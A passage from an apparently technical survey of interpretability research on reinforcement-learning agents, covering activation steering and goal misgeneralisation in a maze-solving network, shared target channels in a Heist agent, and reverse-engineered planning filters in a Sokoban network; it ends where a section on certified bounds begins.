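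Scores for individual targets also varied widely around the average. With edits to the seven most effective channels, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the path from the start to the top-right corner but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from that path. Much of the success near the path is due to the agent's existing tendency to go that way, but the edits raised the score at every distance.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits for finding cheese outside the eleven channels. That is likely, but the edits may also have been less effective because an artificial spike differs from the pattern that real cheese produces in those channels. Copying the activations of all eleven channels from a maze with cheese at the target would have been a fairer comparison.

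### The cheese vector

The researchers also steered the agent with differences between activations. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be the activations at the same layer for maze $m$, with the cheese at $c$ and the agent at $p$. They computed the activations at the starting square $s$ with and without cheese, and took the difference:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(m, c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s)$$

They then added a multiple of this cheese vector, $\alpha v_{\text{cheese}}$, to the activations wherever the agent was in the maze. On the starting square, subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) leaves exactly $A(m, \varnothing, s)$ by definition, so the later layers receive the same input as if there were no cheese. On other squares, the activations also depend on the agent's new position, so the result needs testing.

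Subtracting the vector in 100 mazes reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent move incoherently, so the effect was not due to general disruption.

The structure of the network explains part of this success. At this layer, a single pixel can affect a block of at most 10 by 10 positions in each channel, or roughly 15 maze squares across. If the cheese is farther than that from both the starting square and the agent, no activation depends on both the cheese and either of the agent's two positions. In any such maze, subtracting the vector has the same effect as erasing the cheese. At shorter distances, the effects often matched, but in a few mazes they did not.

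Adding the vector had almost no effect on the agent's behavior. The vector also failed to transfer to most other mazes, working only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Both results suggest that the vector represents cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide that cheese from the network, while adding it would mostly repeat information the network already has.

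The effect occurs in more than one network. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, reports in a blog post that subtraction worked on all the networks that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained with a 2 by 2 region. He had predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would work on at least seven of the other fourteen networks. He judged the effect by looking at vector fields, so his results don't measure how its strength varied.

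### The top-right vector

Small mazes and irregular walls often leave the extreme top-right square out of reach. The researchers noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the corner when a path led all the way there. They therefore opened such a path in a maze, $m'$, and subtracted the activations for the original maze:

$$v_{\text{top-right}} = A(m', c, s) - A(m, c, s)$$

Adding this vector in the original maze made the agent more likely to go to the corner, including in the maze where it had previously stopped at a dead end. In that maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding the full vector had a strong effect, and adding twenty times the vector sent the agent down and left. Subtracting the vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner writes that he does not know why. Perhaps there is no signal for the subtraction to remove because the original maze has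 no open path to the extreme corner.

A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another. But when Turner took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a larger one, the agent went to the centre. Small mazes sit in the middle of the 25 by 25 grid, so their top-right corner is near the centre of the image. The vector may therefore represent a place in the image rather than a general tendency to go up and right.

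The researchers also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The agent then ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The researchers had not expected the two changes to combine so well, because the network had encountered neither during training.

How a researcher builds such a vector affects what it can reveal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) tests difference vectors on a policy that can reach its goal by two routes in a small grid world. These vectors contrast activations from all the steps of successful trips along one route with those from the other. Agents on different routes are also in different positions, so the contrast mixes the choice of route with the agent's position. The cheese vector's contrast is cleaner because its two images differ only in the cheese.

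### A goal or a belief about the cheese

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. When they first presented the work online, a reader objected that channel 55 might simply encode where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change an agent's belief about the cheese's location, whatever the agent wants. The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control more capable agents, since an agent with complicated plans could respond to a changed belief in many ways.

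The researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the agent to a target that moves with the cheese. On this view, any motivation consists of simple mechanical steps, and one of them may well be recording where the cheese is. They added that different channels seemed to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Raising an activation in channel 88 had much the same effect as raising one in channel 55, but channel 42 worked only in some parts of the maze.

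Several results favour the narrower reading, that the channels encode location. The cheese vector works only near the cheese's original position, and adding it does not strengthen the agent's pursuit. The +5.5 edit to channel 55 may need to be so large because the other ten channels receive no signal at the target in that experiment. Otherwise it would seem to count against this reading, since the channel normally reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese and encoding location shouldn't require a value nine times as high. The best settings fit this explanation, because they fell as more channels were edited, from +5.5 for one channel to +2.3 for seven and +1.0 for all eleven.

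This maze agent can't show whether the channels encode where the cheese is or a drive to reach it, because the agent has only one use for the cheese's location. If an agent were trained to seek cheese in some mazes and avoid it in others, a location signal should stay the same while later layers use it differently, whereas a signal for wanting the cheese should change. Heist, where the agent has several targets in turn, comes closer to such a test.

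The researchers identified channels that influence the route but did not trace how the later layers turn a patch of positive activation into a move, so neither reading describes a complete circuit.

### Misgeneralisation in the last convolutional layer

A follow-up analysis of the same network compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes. When its activations summed to more than 30 in a maze with the cheese in the training region, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. Channel 73 played the same role for moving right.

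The analysis then covered decision squares where the sum for channel 73 was above 30. When the cheese was in the training region, going right led to it in 98% of these cases, and the agent went right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right 98% of the time, but right led to the cheese in only about a third of the cases and to the corner in the rest. The dense layers therefore responded to the channel much as they had in training, but the channel no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was. The two sets of mazes also differed in how far the decision square was from the cheese and the corner, which may explain part of the contrast.

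Setting channel 121 to zero tests whether such a channel causes movement. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, this change raised the share in which the agent reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. The result supports the claim that the channel pushes the agent up. It is weaker evidence that the channel is responsible for the agent's wrong goal, because the way to that corner is rarely up, so weakening any upward tendency should help. Mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner would have been a useful comparison.

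The channels in the last layer also can't explain why the network prefers the corner, because they depend on all the earlier layers. The result narrows the search to the layers between channel 55, which marks the cheese, and channels 73 and 121, which often point to the corner instead. Even in the last layer, many channels contribute to the agent's choice of move. In one maze, the agent still headed for the cheese with the sixteen most important channels set to zero.

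### Predicting the route in a new maze

The network's weights give some reason to expect the cheese-tracking channels to work in unexamined mazes. The filters are the same at every position, and by this layer pooling has shrunk the image by a factor of four in each direction. In any image, moving a patch of pixels four pixels left therefore moves its activations exactly one position left, provided that the patch covers everything those activations depend on and lies away from the edges. This explains how a detector trained on cheese in one corner can work in another. But the walls around the cheese are usually different in a new maze, and then the guarantee does not apply.

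The label "cheese" may also be too specific. Trim and Grayston observe that the maze images contain only four kinds of colour: dark brown, light brown, grey and the yellow of the cheese. A channel that responds to anything yellow would pass every test described here. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Adding a yellow object that earns no reward would show whether channel 55 also responds to yellow things other than cheese.

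A channel that located the cheese perfectly would still not show which way the agent will turn. Channel 55 can mark the cheese in a maze where the agent goes to the corner, and how the later layers weigh the cheese against the corner is still unknown. The experiments also do not test whether the strength of the eleven channels predicts the agent's choice in a new maze. For now, someone who knows only that the network has located the cheese can do no better than always predict that the agent will go to it, which is correct in 71.4% of mazes with a decision square. Using the three distances, which can be measured without examining the network, raises the accuracy to 82.4%.

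## Heist: one set of channels for several goals

The maze solver only looked for cheese, so the same channels could record where the target was and steer the agent towards it. Heist, another maze game, has up to four targets. The agent must collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order to open the matching locks, and then reach a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis supervised by Jonathan Shock. The thesis found that in the later convolutional layers, the same channels respond to all four objects, but at different strengths.

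### Collecting keys that open nothing

The author used the reduced design with five convolutional layers from *Understanding RL Vision*, the CoinRun study, and trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps. Researchers usually train on a fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, but this small network learned to play only when trained on an unlimited supply of new levels. With that training, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

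The author originally planned to study how the agent chooses between targets, and built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, shuffling the objects between trials. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but 93% of the time it collected the blue key. During training, the agent always had to collect a blue key first, so this habit did no harm. The behaviour in the maze resembles the goal misgeneralisation described earlier, since the agent skilfully follows an order that no longer serves a purpose.

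### Swapping the object at the end of the maze

To see how the network represents the four objects, the author placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm, then let the policy play. At each step, the author recorded four versions of the screen with the same walls and agent position but a different object: a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The author calls these parallel rollouts. Because the agent's moves are the same in all four, any difference in the activations must come from the object.

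For each channel, the author averaged the activations over all positions and plotted the average over time. The four lines rose and fell together but at different heights. Their correlations averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. The author concludes that the strength of a shared signal encodes which object is the target.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. All four recordings contain the same moving agent, so a channel that did not respond to the objects at all would give a correlation of 1. The gaps between the lines are more informative. In a channel specific to blue keys, one line would differ from the other three, which would coincide. In the conv4a channels that varied most between objects, all four lines were separate.

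### Adding the same number everywhere

If strength encodes the target, changing the strength might change the target. The author returned to the cross-shaped maze and added a single number, the offset, to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Offset | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
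| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |

The agent could still navigate, although it more often collected nothing when the offset was extreme. Offsets in the later layers were the least effective at steering it to the gem. The gem's share was at most 3% with offsets in conv4a but reached 50% with offsets in the first layer, conv1a. Difference vectors like those Mini and colleagues used in the maze solver gave far less control in Heist.

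A short calculation helps to explain why the agent could still navigate. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations $a_i$ with weights $w_i$. Adding an offset $c$ to all of them gives

$$\sum_i w_i (a_i + c) = \sum_i w_i a_i + c \sum_i w_i$$

The extra term is the same in every maze, so the offset works like a change to the unit's constant. Pooling and ReLU complicate the calculation, but the offset still contains no information about where anything is. The agent finds the green key 94% of the time, whichever arm the key is in, so it must get the key's location from the original activations. The network therefore represents the green key's position even when the agent would normally go for the blue one.

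The calculation also suggests why a good offset is hard to predict. An offset's effect depends on the sums of the weights, and training did not tie those sums to particular keys. The author found the values in the table by trying a range of offsets and acknowledges that it is hard to know in advance which will work.

### Negative activations around unfinished business

The author next followed the channels through complete, unaltered episodes. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped whenever the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

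Plotting the channel's activations as an image showed where the jumps came from. Strongly negative activations followed the corridors that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object changed to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

It may explain the offsets. Adding 4.8 to every activation makes the early part of an episode look more like a later part, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The size is plausible, since 4.8 is about 40% of the total rise in channel 18. By the same reasoning, subtracting a number should strengthen the preference for the blue key, but it sent the agent to the red one. The author suggests some kind of wraparound effect but has no firm explanation.

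One experiment tested the gating by setting the activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero, a technique called clamping. The maze did not change, and the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm in 100% of trials. When the objects were then shuffled, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever they contained.

The author dropped channels one at a time, checking whether the effect survived, and found that clamping just 13 of the layer's 32 channels still gave 100% avoidance. Removing one more could lower the success rate by up to 25%. This procedure finds one sufficient set, and a different order of removal might have led to another.

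*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* gives two interpretations of the negative activations that do not fit together well: they suppress future objectives until their turn comes, and they mark places worth visiting. If they suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have released it and attracted the agent. The agent stayed away, so the test favours the second interpretation, under which setting them to zero makes an arm look like one the agent has already cleared.

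Even this reading needs care, because clamping erases positive activations along with negative ones. The effect of the negative activations depends on the next step in the network. If that step is a ReLU, it turns both −12.6 and −0.8 into zero, so the negative regions never reach the dense layers and clamping must work by removing positive activations. The CoinRun design also includes L2 pooling, which squares the activations. If pooling comes before any ReLU, a block of activations at −12 has the same effect as a block at +12.

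In that case, the red-key result is also less strange. Subtracting 5.8 would change the value in an unvisited corridor from −12 to −17.8, and the value in a cleared one from 0 to −5.8. Both values would produce a stronger signal than before, so a negative offset would not simply return the agent to an earlier stage.

In the shuffled mazes, the effect of clamping depended on the place and not on the object there, so it does not support the claim that different strengths stand for different objects. It does bear on whether the maze solver's channels encoded the location of the cheese or a drive to reach it, which was left open. In Heist, the gating signal covers every place the agent still has to visit, including the locations of later targets, so it looks more like a record of what remains than a marker of the current goal.

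### What a sparse autoencoder could have separated

There is another possible explanation for channels that respond to everything. The network might have a separate direction for each object, with the directions overlapping so that each channel takes part in several. Sparse autoencoders, like those DuPlessie used on Ms. Pac-Man agents, are meant to undo this kind of mixing. At each position, the autoencoder turns the 32 activations $a$ into features $f$, called latents, and uses them to reconstruct the original:

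$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

With the fourfold expansion the author chose, there are 128 latents. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

where $d_i$, a column of $W_d$, is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large latents, which favours reconstructions that use only a few.

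If blue and green keys have different directions, a separate latent can reconstruct each key, so the penalty favours separating them. If the three keys instead share one direction of length 1, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, a single latent can take these three values at penalties of $\lambda$, $2\lambda$ and $3\lambda$. Three separate latents would incur the same penalties, so the penalty doesn't favour splitting the keys, and a code based purely on strength would survive in the autoencoder.

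The author trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a. When their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. To look for object-specific latents, the author used a forked maze with all four objects at the ends of its arms, then set one latent at one position to a chosen value and recorded which object the agent pursued. Individual latents could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on the value. The original channels behaved in much the same way.

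We would expect this from a strength code, and the author takes it as confirmation that the sharing is real. But an autoencoder with a weak sparsity penalty could give the same result by copying the channels. It needs only 64 latents to copy 32 channels, one for the positive part of each and one for the negative part, and those latents would behave like the channels. The reconstructions explained nearly 100% of the variation in the activations, which is compatible with such copying. Repeating the test with stronger penalties, which discourage copying, would show whether object-specific latents appear.

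Most of the successful edits also required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. These edits show how the weights respond to extreme inputs, and the author warns against treating them as a model of ordinary play.

### Reading the target from each layer

The author also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work from weighted sums of a layer's activations. One set predicted the current target and the other the direction in which to move:

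| Layer | Direction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| conv2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| conv3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| conv4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| First dense layer | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| Second dense layer | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Third dense layer | 21.1% | 20.4% |

According to the paper, the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers turn it into a movement. The roles are less separate than that, because the probe for direction did nearly as well on conv3a as on the second dense layer. The order of the keys is also fixed, so a probe can infer the current target from which keys are left. An accuracy of 99.3% on the target may therefore mean only that the layer represents the objects on the screen.

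The lowest scores are hard to interpret too. Five individual channels in conv1a identified blue keys with over 90% accuracy, five did so for red keys and three for the gem. A probe on the entire layer can use all of those channels, so its score of 20% suggests a problem with the probe or a difference in how the author measured accuracy. The probe also could not decode the direction from the final dense layer, even though that layer produces the action scores in this design.

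The single-channel results also limit the main finding, because the first layer has channels that specialise in one object and the sharing appears only later in the network.

### Following activations through an episode

Searching the later layers of the Heist network for one channel per object, much as Mini and colleagues searched for cheese channels, would have missed the shared code. The probes and autoencoders did not reveal how activation levels changed during play. The author credits the discovery to plotting average activations over whole episodes and recommends trying this on other networks that researchers think they already understand.

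Such plots can't identify a cause on their own. When the agent collects a key, the key disappears from the screen, a lock may open, and the agent has also moved. Any of these changes could make an average jump. The parallel rollouts complement the plots because they change only the object.

All of this evidence comes from one game and one small architecture, and most of it from a single saved version of the network. Spatial gating also appeared in versions from other points in training, but the roles of individual channels drifted. Channel 18 may therefore have a different role after further training, even if spatial gating remains.

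The strength code may not carry over to a new maze, because a channel's average also depends on the walls, the length of the corridors and the other objects on the screen. A blue key in one maze could produce the same average as a green key in another, and someone who knew only the levels from the T-shaped maze would then name the wrong object. Repeating the parallel rollouts in many mazes would show how often the ranges for the four objects overlap.

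## Sokoban: reading a planning algorithm from the weights

In the maze and Heist networks, researchers found channels that mark targets, but they did not trace how the later layers turn those marks into a route. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of that process in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They labelled most of its channels, then used the filters between them to work out how the network starts, extends and discards plans. Because the filters' weights are the same for every board, such an explanation could also cover boards that nobody has examined.

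### The game and the network

A Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets on a grid of walls and floor. The agent pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

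The network receives a 10 by 10 image with one coloured pixel per square. Its design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which combined convolution with memory and let the network compute several times before each move:

- An encoder of two convolutional layers, with no nonlinearity, converts the image into 32 channels.
- Three recurrent convolutional layers, with 32 channels each, run three times per move. Each layer takes in the encoder's output, the output of the layer below and its own previous output. The top layer also feeds the bottom one on the next run.
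- A dense layer of 256 units produces the action probabilities and the value estimate.

The grid never shrinks between the encoder and the dense layer, so every square of the board has its own position in all 96 recurrent channels. The recurrent filters cover 3 by 3 squares, so information mostly travels one square per convolution.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained this network of about 1.3 million parameters on 900,000 levels. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. If it processes the opening screen six extra times before moving, it solves 81.3% of medium levels and 49.7% of hard ones. This improvement from extra computation is what one would expect of a network that plans.

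Each recurrent layer updates its memory with four gates, $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$, and every gate is a convolution followed by a squashing function:

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{prev}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

The layer passes on two grids, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. When the researchers reset the carried-over cell state to its average value at the start of each move, performance fell by 21%. Fixing the gate $f$ lowered performance by less than 3%, but fixing $h$ or any of the other gates ($i$, $j$ and $o$) left the network unable to solve any level. The researchers therefore concentrated on $h$ and those three gates.

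### What probes had shown

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had studied another network of this design, which received an 8 by 8 board as symbols instead of colours. Citing Atrey and colleagues, they decided against saliency maps because these can depend on subjective interpretation, and trained linear probes instead. For each square, a probe took the 32 activations at that position in one layer and predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Another probe predicted which side the agent would next enter the square from.

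A probe of this kind has only 160 weights and takes input from only one square, so it can hardly compute a route by itself. The probes far outperformed similar ones that used the raw board, which means the network had already computed information about its future moves.

Bush and colleagues then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to make the network choose a longer route than usual in hand-built levels. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the agent's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In the examples they looked at, the decoded plans also seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

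Probes show that a plan exists, but not what computes it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compares the values of rival plans. They found none and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in that sense. Later analysis of the network's filters suggested otherwise.

### Path channels on a small board

A path channel marks the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Here is a corner of a simple level, with walls all around it:

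| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| Row 2 | agent | box | floor | floor |
| Row 3 | wall | wall | wall | floor |
| Row 4 | wall | wall | wall | target |

The box has to go right twice and then down twice. In the finished plan, box-right channels are active in row 2 at columns 2 and 3, and box-down channels are active in column 4 at rows 2 and 3. These positions determine the order of the moves, which no channel records. A push to the right from column 2 takes the box to column 3, where the box-right channels are active again.

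To push a box down, the agent must stand above it. One filter that Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies box-down activations into an agent-down channel one square higher. In the example, this would mark column 4 at rows 1 and 2. After the second push to the right, the agent is in row 2, column 3, and has to walk around the box through row 1. The agent channels have their own extension filters, which can fill in this detour of one step up and one step right.

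Four "grid next-action" channels, one for each direction, then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square (in this example, a move to the right). The network takes the maximum of each channel and copies it across the entire grid in one of four "pooled next-action" channels. The dense layer gets the move from these pooled channels. Once the box has moved, the encoder's response to the new positions cancels the part of the plan that the agent has carried out.

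Sometimes one box must move right from a square and another must later move down from the same square. The network stores the later move in a separate long-term channel. The active box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel at that square until the first box has gone. The mark for "down" then passes from the long-term to the short-term channel. Together, these channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

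The actual channels are less tidy than the example. Many are offset from the board by a square or two, which the researchers corrected for, and some mark a planned move with a negative activation instead of a positive one.

### Testing the labels

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance much more than erasing other channels' memory. At each move, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of a group of channels with those the network would produce from the previous screen alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes what the channels had built up over earlier moves but keeps what they can compute in a single move.

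Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while resetting the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, the researchers also reset 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Group size therefore explains only part of the difference. The 10.5% loss suggests that some useful memory lies outside the path channels.

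They also edited channels according to their labels, to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. The test covered 10,000 moves:

| Group | Channels | What they mark | Action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Moves in two or more directions | not given |
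| Grid next action | 4 | Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | Next move, at every square | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, some boxes or the agent | not given |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | not given |

The 99.7% score for the channels that give the dense layer the next move is not surprising, but it confirms the last step of the explanation. The 86.3% score for box channels is better evidence about planning, because an edit to a box channel passes through several stages before it affects the action. Agent channels scored lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and agent channels matter little during those moves.

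The count is also generous, because an edit succeeded if it produced any alternative action. In the 2024 study, the probe for box directions scored 82.5% when any alternative direction counted, but 49.3% on average when it had to produce a particular one. The score for the box channels might fall as much under the stricter count.

### The algorithm in the filters

The encoder has no nonlinearity, so its two layers and the first filters of a recurrent layer combine exactly into one 9 by 9 filter from coloured pixels to a gate. Many of these filters start a segment of a plan by activating squares ahead of a box, in the channel's direction, and squares leading up to a target. In the small example, a box-right segment starts at the box and a box-down segment starts just above the target.

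Plan-extension filters then lengthen both segments. Along a row of floor, their effect on a box-right channel has roughly the form

$$a'_x = w_f\, a_{x-1} + w_b\, a_{x+1} + \text{other inputs}$$

where $a_x$ is the activation at column $x$. The weight $w_f$ extends a plan forward from a box, and $w_b$ extends it backward from a target. In the example, the segment from the box grows through columns 3 and 4 of row 2, while the segment from the target grows up column 4. They meet at row 2, column 4.

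Turn filters connect channels for different directions, so a box-right segment can continue as a box-down one. They are weaker than the straight filters, so a plan tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these filters to a transition model, the part of a planning program that computes where each action leads. Moving a box right puts it one square to the right, and the filter shifts the activation by the same distance.

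Extension alone would carry the box-right segment into the wall beyond column 4. The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values at walls and targets, which cancel the activation that would otherwise extend a plan into a wall or past its target.

Negative activations also let the network erase a path that leads to a dead end. A filter that carries a positive activation to the next square also carries a negative one, so a negative activation at a wall spreads back along the segment and erases it. In one 20 by 20 level, the segment growing from the target reached a junction, continued straight up, turned and hit a wall. The negative activation there spread back and weakened the plan at the junction. The other branch could then grow, and it connected with the segment from the box.

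To test this explanation, the researchers made the activations at that wall positive, and the network planned a route through it. They then searched 512 levels for plan marks that lost more than half their activation in one step and were next to a square with a negative activation. Making the negative square positive preserved the mark in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. On these figures, backward pruning explains most of these losses in long-term plans but only about half in short-term plans. The researchers note that negative activations in short-term channels also have other uses, including the competition between directions described below.

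A simpler network had shown similar behaviour in 2023, at the start of the research that led to the Sokoban work. According to *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, that network solved loop-free mazes by marking dead ends as negative. A junction became negative once every branch beyond it was negative, and this continued until only the path between the two goals remained.

When two routes for a box remain, the short-term channels compete, and a small initial lead can decide the outcome. At each square, every direction strengthens itself and subtracts from the others. For example, if "down" starts with an activation of 0.6 and "right" with 0.5, and each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus the other's old value, the activations are 0.40 and 0.15 after one round and 0.45 and −0.18 after two.

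Taufeeque and colleagues studied a level with two equally good routes and saw one route become slightly stronger and soon suppress the other. When they zeroed the filters between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### What makes a path win

The strength of a path's activations therefore determines whether the network keeps that path, much as a value would in an ordinary planning program. This may be why the 2024 search for a separate value for each plan failed. But activation strength differs from a value based on the reward, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the activations do not measure a path's length.

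The network's preference for short routes is a by-product of how it builds them. The researchers demonstrated this by starting the network with two nearly complete plans already in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer plan three squares short, it chose the shorter one. In ordinary play, plans grow from nothing at about one square per convolution, so the shorter route usually connects first. Ordinary levels would therefore have done little to distinguish a preference for short routes from a preference for the first route to connect.

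In the slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for plans that score well by some criterion. Whether the term fits depends on how strictly one defines search. The network extends several partial plans and keeps the stronger ones, but it never forms a complete future board or gives a whole plan a single score. The conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), has a more modest title, and its abstract refers to a "planning-like algorithm" without mentioning a value function.

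### Larger boards and other training runs

If the explanation is right, it should predict what happens on boards unlike those in training. The dense layer accepts only 10 by 10 grids, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that computes the next action from the last recurrent layer. The probe's action matched the dense layer's on 77.9% of moves in medium levels. With the probe, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that fit within the original 10 by 10 size. Larger levels are often harder, so the gap is not due to size alone. In zig-zag corridors, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on boards 16 by 16 or larger, no matter how much extra time it had.

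The extension filters can explain these failures. If each step along a corridor multiplies the activation by 0.9, the activation falls to 0.35 after 10 squares and to 0.04 after 30, which is too weak to guide the agent. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor to 1.08, so the signal no longer fades, and the gates' squashing functions keep it from growing without limit.

The real network behaved this way. On a 40 by 40 board, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares and it failed to solve the level. After Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the filters, the plans reached farther and the network solved it. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 getting stuck. With a factor of 1.2, the network also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25.

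This is a good test, because the researchers used their explanation to repair a failure without retraining. But they scaled all the filters that act on the hidden state, including those that prune plans and make directions compete, so the success doesn't isolate the effect of the extension filters. The levels were also hand-built. Comparing solve rates on ordinary large levels with and without scaling would show how widely the repair works.

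The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, and in all four, each direction again reinforced itself and inhibited the others. This competition is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the networks all share the same architecture and game, and the researchers acknowledge that a different architecture or game might lead to a quite different algorithm.

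### The part without an explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their analysis of weights applies to all inputs, unlike explanations of language models that hold for a single prompt. This is true of the individual filters, since on any board an activation of $a$ at one square adds $w_f a$ to a gate at the next square. But whether the plan extends to that square also depends on the gate's other inputs and on the other gates that multiply the result. "Plans extend along free floor" therefore describes the activations that usually occur, and the researchers support it with examples and interventions.

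The clear patterns of straight extension and competition are averages over many filters. When the researchers plotted the individual filters that link box-down channels to one another, many had the expected pattern but most did not. An average can describe the filters' combined effect well if the channels carry similar signals, but it doesn't show what each filter contributes on an unusual board.

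The labels also fit some channels better than others. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the moves that followed. For box channels, the correlation averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 when they used the board alone, which is good evidence that these channels carry plans. For the 29 combined-path channels it was 0.48, not much above the 0.40 for the 21 channels with no label. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the test ignores rejected plans and gradual changes in strength. Even so, they seem to have been unsure about one long-term box-down channel, which their notes describe as "longer-term down moves?"

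People had to inspect all 96 channels to label them. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, network pruning and automated circuit discovery, but none worked well on this network. Their slides suggest using the network as a test case for automating such research. In a related test, described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no internet access. Across its reports, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings by Bush and colleagues, while two other AI research systems recovered at most about 2.

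The team did better at finding what probes could decode than at interventions and deeper explanations. It missed that the network plans from both ends. All 11 findings came from work with probes, so the test doesn't show whether AI agents could recover an algorithm from the filters.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. They also don't know why its plans tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction.

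Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can make the network choose a different plan, even when the new route is no better. Predicting the plan for a new board from its layout and the published account of the filters is therefore less reliable than reading it from the path channels. Someone with access to those channels can usually read the plan once it has formed.

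## What can be proved about images a policy has not seen

The account of the Sokoban network's filters does not reliably predict the network's plan for a new board. A certificate proves a narrower property, such as that the policy's preferred action stays the same, but proves it for every image in a stated set. The impossibility theorems described earlier apply to attribution scores, so they do not rule out such certificates.

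### Interval bounds on two pixels

Image A of the two-pixel policy has brightnesses (1, 0.5), a jump logit of 1.5 and a wait logit of 1. Suppose each pixel may change by up to $e$. To prove that jumping stays more probable than waiting, we can work out the lowest value each part of the network could take, one layer at a time:

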